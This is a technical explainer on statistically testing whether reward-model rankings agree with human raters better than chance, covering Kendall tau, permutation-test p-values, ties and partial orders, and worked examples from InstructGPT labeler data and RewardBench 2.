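# Testing whether reward-model rankings agree with human raters better than chance

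## How agreement between two rankings is counted and what chance means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score as a prediction of human preference. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training the model on pairs of responses in which a human rater, or an automatic substitute, preferred one to the other. The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Newer designs exist, but *Open Rubric System* (2026) still describes the single-score reward model as the standard choice in RLHF.

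Reward-model scores have no natural unit. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j is 1/(1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), where r_i and r_j are the two responses' scores. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 2.3 therefore means little by itself, and nobody can subtract it from a rater's opinion to get an error. Raters mostly rank responses, pick the better of two, or rate them on a short scale. Both the scores and the raters' judgments put responses in order, so people compare the orders.

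Researchers test reward models on benchmarks because this takes much less compute than training a language model and seeing what happens. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected. Benchmark scores were less closely linked to the results of RLHF training. A low score was a rough warning of poor results, but decent and good reward models led to much the same result. The benchmark also tests mainly for correct answers rather than personal taste, so it supports the comparison with human raters only indirectly.

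### Counting pairs

In an invented example, a rater ranks four responses to one prompt A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A reward model scores A 1.9, B 0.4, C 2.3 and D −0.8, so it ranks them C, A, B, D. The four responses form six pairs. A pair is concordant if the rater and the reward model put its two responses in the same order, and discordant (also called an inversion) if they put them in opposite orders.

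| Pair | Rater prefers | Model's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1.9 and 0.4 | concordant |
| A and C | A | 1.9 and 2.3 | inversion |
| A and D | A | 1.9 and −0.8 | concordant |
| B and C | B | 0.4 and 2.3 | inversion |
| B and D | B | 0.4 and −0.8 | concordant |
| C and D | C | 2.3 and −0.8 | concordant |

The number of inversions, *D* (italicised to distinguish it from response D), is 2. This is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one order into the other. C swaps with A, then with B.

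Kendall tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, puts this count on a scale from −1 to 1. Its simplest form, tau-a, is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of inversions, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. If no pairs are tied, tau-a also equals 1 − 2*D*/6, where *D* is the number of inversions. For n responses, the 6 becomes n(n − 1)/2. Identical orders then give 1 and reversed orders give −1.

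Without ties, the share of concordant pairs is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 1/3 means that 67% of the pairs agree. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on predicting rewards from images, converts a tau of 0.5 to 75% but mistakenly refers to "consecutive pairs". The formula in the same paper sums over all pairs, not just neighbouring ones. If the raters' order were A, B, C, D and the model's were B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs would agree but only two of the three neighbouring ones.

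### The null hypothesis and the shuffle test

A tau of 1/3 on four responses is weak evidence of agreement, because random scores would often do as well. Finding out how often requires defining "random" and counting the outcomes that reach at least 1/3.

Under the null hypothesis, every assignment of the model's scores to the responses is equally likely, given the rater data. The rater's order and the four scores (1.9, 0.4, 2.3 and −0.8) stay fixed, and only which response gets which score is random. Four responses allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 assignments, whose agreement scores form the random-permutation baseline. The hypothesis does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the skill of the rater. A careless rater makes real agreement harder to detect, but the test remains valid.

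The test itself runs as follows.

1. Compute the agreement score, for instance tau, between the rater data and the model's scores.
2. Shuffle the scores among the responses and leave the rater data alone. (With several prompts, shuffle within each prompt.)
3. Compute the agreement score again, by exactly the same rules.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Report p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as good) / (1 + number of shuffles).

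One shuffle might give A 2.3, B −0.8, C 0.4 and D 1.9. The three pairs that contain A are then concordant and the other three are inversions, so tau is 0. This shuffle does not count as "at least as good" because its tau is not 1/3 or higher.

There are only 24 possible assignments, so one can count them all instead of sampling at random. One assignment has no inversions, three have one and five have two. Nine of the 24 therefore have no more inversions than the model's ranking, which has two, so p = 9/24 = 0.375 (own calculation). A tau of 1/3 on a single ranking of four items is no evidence of better-than-chance agreement.

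The added 1 stands for the observed data. Under the null hypothesis, the assignment the model produced is one of the equally likely ones, so it belongs in the comparison set. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) build the test this way in *Exact testing with random permutations*, where the first permutation on the list leaves everything in place. It adds 1 to the numerator because its agreement equals the observed agreement, and 1 to the denominator because it is a member of the set. The full count of 24 already includes this permutation, so that fraction needs no correction.

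Without the 1, the p-value is the share of shuffles that did at least as well, which can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how this affects the false positive rate. Suppose a tester draws m shuffles and rejects the null hypothesis whenever this share is at most α. If the score never ties, the true false positive rate is (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. At α = 0.05, 20 shuffles give a rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%, while 1,000 shuffles give 51/1,001, or 5.1% (own calculation from their formula).

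Leaving out the 1 hardly matters for a single test with many shuffles, but it matters when somebody runs many tests. In the genetics example in Phipson and Smyth, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each gives about 30 p-values of exactly zero even though no gene has a real effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. Reward-model leaderboards also involve many tests, though fewer. If 100 reward models without any skill were tested separately in six domains, with 99 shuffles per test, about 600/100 = 6 of the p-values computed without the 1 would be zero (own calculation, again assuming scores never tie). With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value from 99 shuffles is 0.01.

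The tester also should not pick and choose among shuffles. The guarantee requires the permutations to form a group, a condition that Hemerik and Goeman criticise the earlier paper's proof for omitting. In a group, applying one permutation after another always gives a permutation in the same set, and the reverse of each permutation is also in the set. All 24 assignments together form a group. A selection such as "only shuffles that move every response", plus the observed order, does not, and the p-value from such a selection can be far too small or far too large.

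The remaining inaccuracy makes false positives rarer than the nominal rate. Tau on four responses can take only seven values, so many shuffles tie with the observed score, and the test counts all of them as "at least as good". Drawing the same shuffle twice has a similar effect, but it is noticeable mainly when there are few distinct outcomes, and a full enumeration is then easy.

### Chance level, spread and ceiling

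People often use "chance" to mean any of three numbers. One is the chance level, which is the mean agreement score over the shuffles. In a complete ranking of four items, each pair is equally likely to agree or disagree by chance, so the chance level is three inversions out of six, a tau of 0, or 50% of pairs. The chance level depends on the task. When a reward model has to give the top score to the one correct response out of four, random scores succeed 25% of the time, as Malik and colleagues note, compared with 50% when there are two responses.

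The spread is how far a random result typically lands from that mean, and a percentage cannot be judged without it. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, reports that a public reward model picked the human winner in 57.3% of 195 coding pairs. If each pair comes from its own prompt, shuffling within a pair is equivalent to a coin toss, and the standard deviation of the percentage is √(0.5 × 0.5/195), or 3.6 points. The result is about two standard deviations above 50%, which is fairly good evidence that the model agrees with human raters slightly more often than chance. With only 20 pairs, the standard deviation would be 11 points, and chance could easily produce the same 57.3% (own calculation).

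The ceiling is the highest score any assignment could reach, which is a tau of 1 for a complete ranking and scores without ties. Raters' disagreement with each other is a separate limit. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), which uses tau to compare a model judge's ordering with a consensus human ranking, measures this disagreement with Kendall's W, a coefficient that reaches 1 when all annotators give the same ranking. The paper describes a W of 0 as "no agreement beyond chance", but 0 is the lowest possible value, and the chance level is higher. W equals (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m, where m is the number of annotators and ρ is their average pairwise Spearman rank correlation. Random rankings have an average ρ of 0, so their average W is 1/m, or 0.33 for three annotators (own calculation).

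### Ties and missing comparisons

So far the rater has ordered every pair. Real rater data often fall short of that, in one of two ways.

A weak order is a full ranking that allows ties, such as A first, B second, and C and D tied for last. A partial order is a set of consistent preferences that leaves some pairs unordered without treating them as tied. For example, if a rater compared only A with B and C with D, and preferred A and C, we don't know which of A and C the rater prefers. Ties are transitive, so if B ties with C and C ties with D, then B ties with D. Missing comparisons don't work this way. In the partial order above, C is unordered relative to both A and B, yet A beats B.

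Raters often produce both complete rankings and weak orders, which allow ties, and the form they fill in strongly affects which they produce. On the 1-to-5 quality scale that Lambert describes, six responses to one prompt must include at least two with equal ratings. A five-point scale for comparing two responses has a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and forces a choice. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors compare two anonymous language models, with separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares six interfaces, including one that requires a full ranking with no way to express indifference and another that permits it. The same opinion can therefore be recorded as either type of ranking. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites survey research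 in which forced choices yielded more differentiated answers than rating scales, but if a rater has no preference, the extra differentiation is noise that no reward model could predict.

Partial orders arise mostly because people skip comparisons to save effort. A rater who picks the best of four responses orders only three of the six pairs. A project that collects comparisons for only some pairs produces a preference graph, the kind of data in *IF-RewardBench* (2026).

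Ties and gaps in the rater data reduce M, the number of comparable pairs, which are the pairs that the data put in a definite order. The next table shows the effect for four responses and a model without tied scores. The shares are concordant pairs out of all six pairs (own calculation).

| Rater data | M | Chance level | Ceiling | Assignments that reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | 6 | 3/6 = 50% | 100% | 1 of 24 |
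| A > B > C = D | 5 | 2.5/6 = 42% | 83% | 2 of 24 |
| A > B and C > D only | 2 | 1/6 = 17% | 33% | 6 of 24 |

On average a shuffle gets half of the comparable pairs right, which sets the chance level, and the ceiling is M/6. In the second row, swapping the scores of C and D makes no difference, so two assignments are perfect. In the third, A outscores B in half of the assignments and C outscores D in half of those, so a quarter of the assignments are perfect. Tau-a's chance level stays at 0 in all three rows, but its ceiling drops to 0.83 in the second and 0.33 in the third. Tau-b and gamma, other versions of the coefficient, change the divisor to deal with this. Counting only the comparable pairs, as *DualEval* does by dropping ties, restores a chance level of 50% and a ceiling of 100%, but random scores reach that ceiling more often than when all six pairs are comparable.

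The coefficient can be misleading on its own, as in the example. Against the complete ranking, the model's tau-a was 1/3, with p = 9/24. Against the two comparisons in the last row, the model gets both pairs right and tau-a is again 2/6 = 1/3, but here 1/3 is the highest possible value, and p = 6/24 = 0.25.

Ties in the model's scores matter too, and their effect depends heavily on the scoring rule. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) uses a variant of tau that counts a pair as concordant if both sides tie it and as discordant if only one side does. Under that rule, in the second row of the table, a model with four different scores has a chance level of 42% and can never exceed 83%, because it always separates C from D. If the model's two lowest scores are equal, a shuffle gives them to C and D one time in six. Each of the other five pairs also gets the equal scores one time in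 six and is right in half of the remaining shuffles, so it is right 5/12 of the time. The chance level is therefore (1/6 + 5 × 5/12)/6 = 37.5%, and the ceiling is 100%, which the model reaches when C and D get the equal scores and A outscores B. If the two highest scores are equal instead, the chance level is the same, but no assignment gets more than four of the six pairs right, so the ceiling is 67% (own calculation). Two reward models can therefore have different chance levels on the same rater data, so each needs shuffles of its own scores, ties included.

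## Complete rankings of four to nine responses: InstructGPT

For a complete ranking without ties, a short counting argument gives the exact chance distribution. OpenAI collected tens of thousands of rankings for InstructGPT, a 2022 version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. The reward model is long out of date, but it is a useful example because OpenAI published both its accuracy and the rate at which the human labelers agreed with each other.

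### How the labelers ranked responses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. A labeler saw between four and nine responses to one prompt, rated each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked the responses from best to worst. One ranking yields 6 pairwise comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed (own calculation).

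Some rankings contained ties. The labeling interface encouraged labelers to tie responses of similar quality, and the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training. Ties lower the mean and variance of the number of inversions, so the formulas below apply only to rankings without ties.

The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking. With K responses, each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs could use the same response in up to eight separate updates of the model. The researchers then treated all pairs from a prompt as a single training item, which stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on validation data. This also reduced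 computation, because the model processed each response only once instead of once per comparison. In the main text of the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues mention only the reduction in computation.

Because the pairs overlap, a tester who counts 36 pairs from one ranking as independent evidence will be too confident, and the exact chance distribution shows by how much.

### Inversions in a random ranking

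Suppose again that a rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst. We can build any reward-model ranking by inserting the responses one at a time, in the rater's order. A goes in first. B can go below A, which adds no inversion, or above A, which adds one. C can go below both, between them or above both, which adds 0, 1 or 2 inversions respectively. In general, the rater ranks the k-th response below all the earlier ones, so inserting it adds one inversion for each earlier response placed below it, from 0 to k − 1 in total.

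The model in the earlier example ranked the responses C, A, B, D. Inserting A and then B adds no inversions, inserting C above them adds two, and inserting D at the bottom adds none. The total is *D* = 2, as before.

Each sequence of insertions produces a different ranking, and there are 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 sequences for the 24 rankings. If all rankings are equally likely, the k-th response is equally likely to go in any of its k places, wherever the earlier responses went. The numbers of inversions added at each step are therefore independent. Valz and McLeod use the same idea in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall’s τ*, listing the added inversions in what they call an inversion vector, which is (0, 0, 2, 0) for the example.

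The counts for each number of responses follow from the counts for one fewer.

| Responses | *D* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | | | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | | | | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

Six rankings of four responses have exactly three inversions. The fourth response adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 inversions to a ranking of the other three that already has 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. The same step works for any number of responses. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution* includes a few lines of R code that repeat it. For nine responses, the code needs eight rounds of addition instead of a list of all 362,880 rankings. StatsDirect uses the exact distribution for up to 50 items.

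The mean and variance also come from the separate steps. The k-th response adds (k − 1)/2 inversions on average, because all values from 0 to k − 1 are equally likely. The sum over all n responses is

mean of *D* = n(n − 1)/4,

which is half the number of pairs. A number that is equally likely to be any of 0, 1, ..., k − 1 has variance (k² − 1)/12. Independent variances add, so

variance of *D* = the sum of (k² − 1)/12 for k from 1 to n = n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72.

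With four responses, the mean is 3, and the steps contribute 0, 3/12, 8/12 and 15/12 to the variance, for a total of 26/12, or about 2.17. With nine responses, the mean is 9 × 8/4 = 18 and the variance is 9 × 8 × 23/72 = 23.

Since tau is 1 − 4*D*/(n(n − 1)), its variance is 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)). With four responses, this gives a standard deviation of 0.49.

### How little one prompt can show

A standard deviation of 0.49 is large for a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. Only one of the 24 possible rankings of four responses matches the rater's exactly, so a perfect match has p = 1/24, or 0.042. A ranking with a single inversion has p = 4/24, or 0.17. *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient* (Abdi, 2007) gives the example of two experts who rank four wines and disagree about only one pair. Their tau is 0.67, but a random ranking would score at least that high one time in six.

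Abdi also lists the smallest tau that is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for rankings of four to ten items. The table below converts these thresholds to inversions and adds the exact p-values for the ranking lengths in InstructGPT (own calculation).

| Responses | Pairs | Mean of *D* | SD of *D* | SD of tau | Most inversions with p < 0.05 | Pairs that must agree | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
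| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 0 | 100% | 0.042 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.04 | 0.41 | 1 | 90% | 0.042 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.66 | 0.35 | 2 | 87% | 0.028 |
| 7 | 21 | 10.5 | 3.33 | 0.32 | 4 | 81% | 0.035 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 | 4.04 | 0.29 | 6 | 79% | 0.031 |
| 9 | 36 | 18 | 4.80 | 0.27 | 9 | 75% | 0.038 |

Even with nine responses, the two rankings have to agree on three quarters of the pairs for the result to be significant. A reward model that gets 72% of pairs right, about as many as OpenAI's did, would fall just short on a typical prompt.

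The p-values are well below 0.05 in some rows because *D* takes only whole numbers. With six responses, two inversions give p = 0.028 and three give p = 0.068.

Exact counts are best for short rankings. People often replace them with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, which Abdi considers satisfactory above ten items. With four responses and no inversions, the normal distribution gives p = 0.021, half the exact value of 0.042. Adding 0.5 to *D* first, to allow for the gaps between whole numbers, gives 0.045 (own calculation).

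### Adding prompts together

Using many prompts remedies the weak evidence from one. If the tester shuffles scores separately within each prompt, the inversion counts of different prompts are independent under the null hypothesis, and their means and variances both add up. *The null distributions of popular distance functions for rank vectors* (Marden, 2024) provides R code for the number of inversions, with an option for several independent rankings that multiplies the mean and variance by the number of rankings.

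Suppose that a rater ranks four responses to each of 50 prompts, and a reward model's rankings contain 120 inversions in total.

1. Chance would give 50 × 3 = 150 inversions on average.
2. The variance is 50 × 26/12 = 108.3, so the standard deviation is 10.4.
3. The model has 30 fewer inversions than the chance mean, so z = −30/10.4 = −2.9.
4. A normal distribution then gives a one-sided p of about 0.002.

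The model agrees with the raters on 180 of 300 pairs, or 60%, and its mean tau is 0.2 (own calculation). A tau of 0.2 on a single prompt could easily arise by chance, but a mean of 0.2 over 50 prompts is good evidence of weak agreement.

A more accurate model needs fewer prompts. On five prompts with four responses each, a model that gets 70% of pairs right makes 9 inversions out of 30. The exact probability that random rankings would produce 9 or fewer is 373,439 out of 24⁵ = 7,962,624, or 0.047. Five prompts can therefore be just enough to distinguish such a model from chance, although roughly half the time a model this accurate would do worse and miss the threshold (own calculation).

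A tester can combine prompts with different numbers of responses, but the choice of score affects how much weight each prompt gets. If a model inverts 40% of the pairs in 25 prompts with four responses and in 25 with nine, the total is 420 inversions. The chance mean is 525 with a standard deviation of 25.1, so z = −4.2. Averaging the 50 tau values instead gives 0.2, with a chance standard deviation of 0.056, so z = 3.6. The two z-values have opposite signs because fewer inversions mean a higher tau. The total gives more weight to the longer rankings, whose tau values are less noisy, and this makes the agreement easier to detect (own calculation). The average suits a tester who wants every prompt to count equally. It is best to choose the score before looking at the results.

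Prompts may not be independent of each other. If a dataset contains the same prompt twice with nearly identical responses, the reward model will score both sets alike, and the second ranking adds little new evidence. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this by removing prompts that shared a long opening passage and by limiting each user to 200 prompts.

### Why the pairs are not coin tosses

Treating the 300 pairs in the example as independent coin tosses would make the p-value about seven times too small. The mean would still be 150 inversions, but the standard deviation would be √(300 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8.7 instead of 10.4, giving z = −3.5 and a p-value of about 0.0003 (own calculation).

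Six coin tosses for the six pairs among four responses have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of them form a consistent ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. A reward model that gives each response one score cannot produce a cycle. Treating the pairs as independent coin tosses would therefore put the probability of a perfect match on one prompt at 1/64, when the true figure is 1/24.

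An example with three responses is enough to show where the extra variance comes from. As before, the rater ranks them A, B, C and the model ranks them at random.

- The pairs A–B and A–C both agree with the rater if the model puts A first, which has probability 1/3. Two independent tosses would both succeed with probability 1/4.
- The pairs A–C and B–C both agree if the model puts C last, which also has probability 1/3.
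- The pairs A–B and B–C both agree only if the model's order is A, B, C, which has probability 1/6.

The covariance of two pairs is the probability that both agree minus 1/4, which is +1/12 in the first two cases and −1/12 in the third. The covariances within each set of three responses therefore sum to +1/12. Pairs with no response in common, such as A–B and C–D, are independent. For four responses, the variances of the six pairs add up to 6/4. There are four sets of three responses, and each covariance counts twice in the variance of a sum, so the covariances add 2 × 4/12. The total is 26/12, which matches the result of the insertion argument (own calculation). With only some of the comparisons, the variance would depend on which pairs share a response.

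The true variance is (2n + 5)/9 times the coin-toss variance, n(n − 1)/8. This ratio is 1 for two responses, because they form only one pair and the coin-toss variance is correct. It is 1.44 for four responses and 2.56 for nine. Under chance, the agreement rate on the 6 pairs from four responses therefore varies as much as the rate on 4.2 independent pairs, and the 36 pairs from nine responses are equivalent to only 14.1.

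These differences produce false positives. If a tester with many prompts treats the pairwise comparisons as independent coin tosses and uses a one-sided 5% threshold, a reward model with no skill would pass 8.6% of the time with four responses per prompt and 15% of the time with nine (own calculation). The false-positive rate rises with the number of responses ranked, and adding prompts does not reduce it.

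Long rankings are still worth having, but the benefit is much smaller than you would expect from the number of pairs. One ranking of eight responses is equivalent to 12 independent pairs, while two rankings of four, which use the same number of responses, are together equivalent to 8.3.

### Comparing the model with the labelers

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the choices of people who had not supplied their training data. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time, with three random starting points for each combination. On labelers from the training groups, the models' accuracy was 72.4%. On the remaining group, it was 69.6%. (An appendix has the two labels the wrong way round, since the main text calls the result on the remaining group "a small decrease".)

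The paper also reports how often labelers agreed with each other. The earlier conversion from tau to the share of concordant pairs works in reverse, so without ties, an accuracy of *a* corresponds to a tau of 2*a* − 1.

| Comparison | Agreement | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores with a labeler | 50% | 0 |
| Reward model with labelers outside its training groups | 69.6 ± 0.9% | 0.39 |
| Reward model with labelers in its training groups | 72.4 ± 0.4% | 0.45 |
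| Training labelers with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| Separately hired labelers with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |

The values in the tau column are this report's own calculations. They give every pair equal weight and assume that the agreement rates leave out tied pairs, as the training did.

Chance cannot explain these accuracies. If each of the five groups ranked about a fifth of the 33,207 prompts, the accuracy of random scores would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, even if every prompt had only four responses. An accuracy of 69.6% is more than 60 standard deviations above chance (own calculation). With this much data, a very poor reward model, such as one with 52% accuracy, would also pass a test against chance. Comparing the model's accuracy with how often people agree with each other is more informative.

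The reward model should be compared with the training labelers, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, because everyone in the fifth group came from that original team. The separately hired labelers, who agreed 77.3% of the time, supplied no training data and had not gone through OpenAI's screening test. The reward model scored 19.6 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance, which is 87% of the training labelers' 22.6-point margin. Using the separately hired labelers' figure, which is almost five points higher, would lower that percentage considerably.

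### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A reward model's accuracy can exceed 72.6%, the rate at which labelers agree with each other, because the model can learn what most labelers prefer, while a second labeler has personal tastes and makes careless mistakes.

Suppose 80% of labelers prefer response A to response B. Two labelers picked at random both choose A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both choose B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. A model that always chooses A agrees with a random labeler 80% of the time.

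If a share s of labelers is in the majority, two labelers agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², and a model that predicts the majority agrees with one labeler with probability s. The model's agreement rate is higher by (1 − s)(2s − 1), which is zero when labelers all agree or split evenly and positive in between.

The highest accuracy a model could reach is between 72.6% and 83.6%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs (own calculation, which assumes that labelers judge independently and that both measurements use similar pairs). The lower limit applies if labelers are unanimous on 45.2% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A model that always predicts the majority choice then does no better than a second labeler. The upper limit applies if every pair has the same split, which must be 83.6% to 16.4% to produce the observed 72.6% agreement. OpenAI's model scored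 69.6% on unfamiliar labelers, so it was between 3 and 14 points below the best possible result.

A reward model may not be able to reach even that best result, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two labelers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences.

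Narrowing the range from 3 to 14 points would require several labelers for each comparison, to show where they all agree and where they disagree. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target in some cases. For example, when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of that group's members might deserve more weight.

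## One best response out of four: RewardBench 2

Ranking every response to a prompt takes a lot of work, so many benchmarks mark only the best one. RewardBench 2 does this in five of its six domains. Malik and colleagues released it in June 2025 and published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks.

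| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | Small programs |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | A majority vote among model answers, then a person |
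| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that it should not fulfil | A language model with written criteria, and a person for half the prompts |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual question | Nobody case by case, because the wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers | A person |

The shuffle test treats these labels exactly as it would treat a rater's choice.

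Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct and three wrong responses. The previous version, *RewardBench* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used pairs and counted a win when the better response got the higher score. Malik and colleagues added two more wrong responses to lower the chance level from 50% to 25%. This leaves more room for improvement, and they expect it to make low scores in the hard domains more reliable.

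The new format lowers scores even if the questions are no harder. Suppose a model scores the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time. With three wrong responses per prompt, it makes 0.3 errors per prompt on average. It fails on 30% of prompts if it never makes more than one error on a prompt, and on only 10% if it always makes all three errors together, so its score under the new format is between 70% and 90% (own calculation). Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and the format could explain much of that drop.

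At release, the highest overall score was 77.2%, from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge. The best dedicated reward model scored 76.7%. Precise instruction following was the hardest domain, with a top score of 55.3%. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had reached 79.4% in that domain, according to *IF-RewardBench*, which describes RewardBench 2 as close to saturation when measured by pairwise accuracy.

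### Three comparable pairs

In the earlier example, a reward model scored four responses A 1.9, B 0.4, C 2.3 and D −0.8. Suppose the rater only marks A as the best. This gives a partial order with three comparable pairs: A and B, A and C, and A and D. The model orders two of them correctly and inverts A and C, so *D*, the number of inversions, is 1.

RewardBench 2 labels the other three responses "wrong" without ranking them. One might use the letter u once and another in every sentence, so a model that scores them differently has not made a mistake. If a tester recorded the three as tied and counted any difference in their scores as an error, a model that gave all four responses different scores could get at most three of the six pairs right, even if it scored A highest.

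A shuffle is equally likely to give A the highest, second-highest, third-highest or lowest score. *D* is the number of wrong responses that score above A, so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. The next table compares this distribution with the one from three independent coin tosses, one for each pair.

| *D* | Pairs right | Probability with random scores | Probability with independent tosses |
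|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 67% | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 33% | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 0% | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Mean of *D* | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance of *D* | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The same data therefore have two chance levels. Top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct response gets the highest score, has a chance level of 25%. Pairwise accuracy has a chance level of 50%, because random scores get 1.5 of the three pairs wrong on average. Given enough prompts, a score of 40% is good evidence that a model does better than chance if it is top-1 accuracy, and worse than chance if it is pairwise accuracy.

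A model can even be at chance on top-1 accuracy and well above chance on pairwise accuracy. If it ranks the correct response first on 25% of prompts, second on 50% and third on 25%, its top-1 accuracy is 25%, the same as random scoring, but its pairwise accuracy is 67% (own calculation). Such a model can recognise bad responses but doesn't help pick the best one.

The variance is larger than for coin tosses because all three pairs contain A. If A's score is high, it probably wins all three comparisons, and if it is low, it probably loses all three. The results of any two pairs have a covariance of +1/12, as in the three-response example for complete rankings, so the three covariances add 2 × 3/12 = 0.5 to the coin-toss variance of 0.75. Unlike in a complete ranking, no negative covariances offset them.

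For instance, a model might get 260 of the 480 pairs right (54%) on 160 prompts. Random guessing would average 240 correct pairs, with a standard deviation of √(160 × 1.25) = 14.1, so the model is 1.4 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.08. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard deviation of 11.0 and a p-value below 0.04. With many prompts and a 5% threshold, a reward model with no skill would pass this incorrect test 10% of the time (own calculation).

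Top-1 accuracy avoids this problem because each prompt contributes a single success or failure, but it discards information, since a prompt counts as a failure whether the model ranks the correct response second or last. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed and the correct response has a slightly higher mean than the wrong ones. Detecting this small advantage with top-1 accuracy takes about 60% more prompts than with pairwise accuracy and the correct variance (own calculation). Top-1 accuracy is still the natural choice if the model will be used for best-of-N sampling.

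### Two judges near chance

*IF-RewardBench* lists the scores of 15 judges on the 160 instruction-following prompts of RewardBench 2. Two small general language models scored lowest, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with 0.294 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 0.331.

The paper doesn't name the measure, but it is almost certainly top-1 accuracy. All 15 scores are whole multiples of 1/160, while pairwise accuracy would come in multiples of 1/480, only about a third of which are also multiples of 1/160. Malik and colleagues also report a similar top-1 score for one dedicated reward model (0.419 there and 0.388 here).

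Random scores would get 40 of the 160 prompts right on average, with a standard deviation of √(160 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 5.5 prompts, or 0.034 as a proportion.

| Judge | Correct | Standard deviations above chance | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 47 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53 | 2.4 | 0.013 |

I calculated the p-values from the binomial distribution. Llama's result is distinguishable from chance at the 5% level, but Qwen's is not. Reaching that level takes 50 correct answers, or 31.3%. In the Focus domain, which has 495 prompts, 28.5% would be enough.

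With 15 judges, one might pass by luck. Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on. The 13 better judges pass easily, so Llama's p-value only has to be below 0.05/2 = 0.025, and it is.

Llama's six-prompt lead doesn't show that it is the better judge, because the standard error of the difference would be about eight prompts if the two models' errors were independent. The order reverses on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of pairs with a chance level of 50%, where Qwen gets 61.1% and Llama 43.9%.

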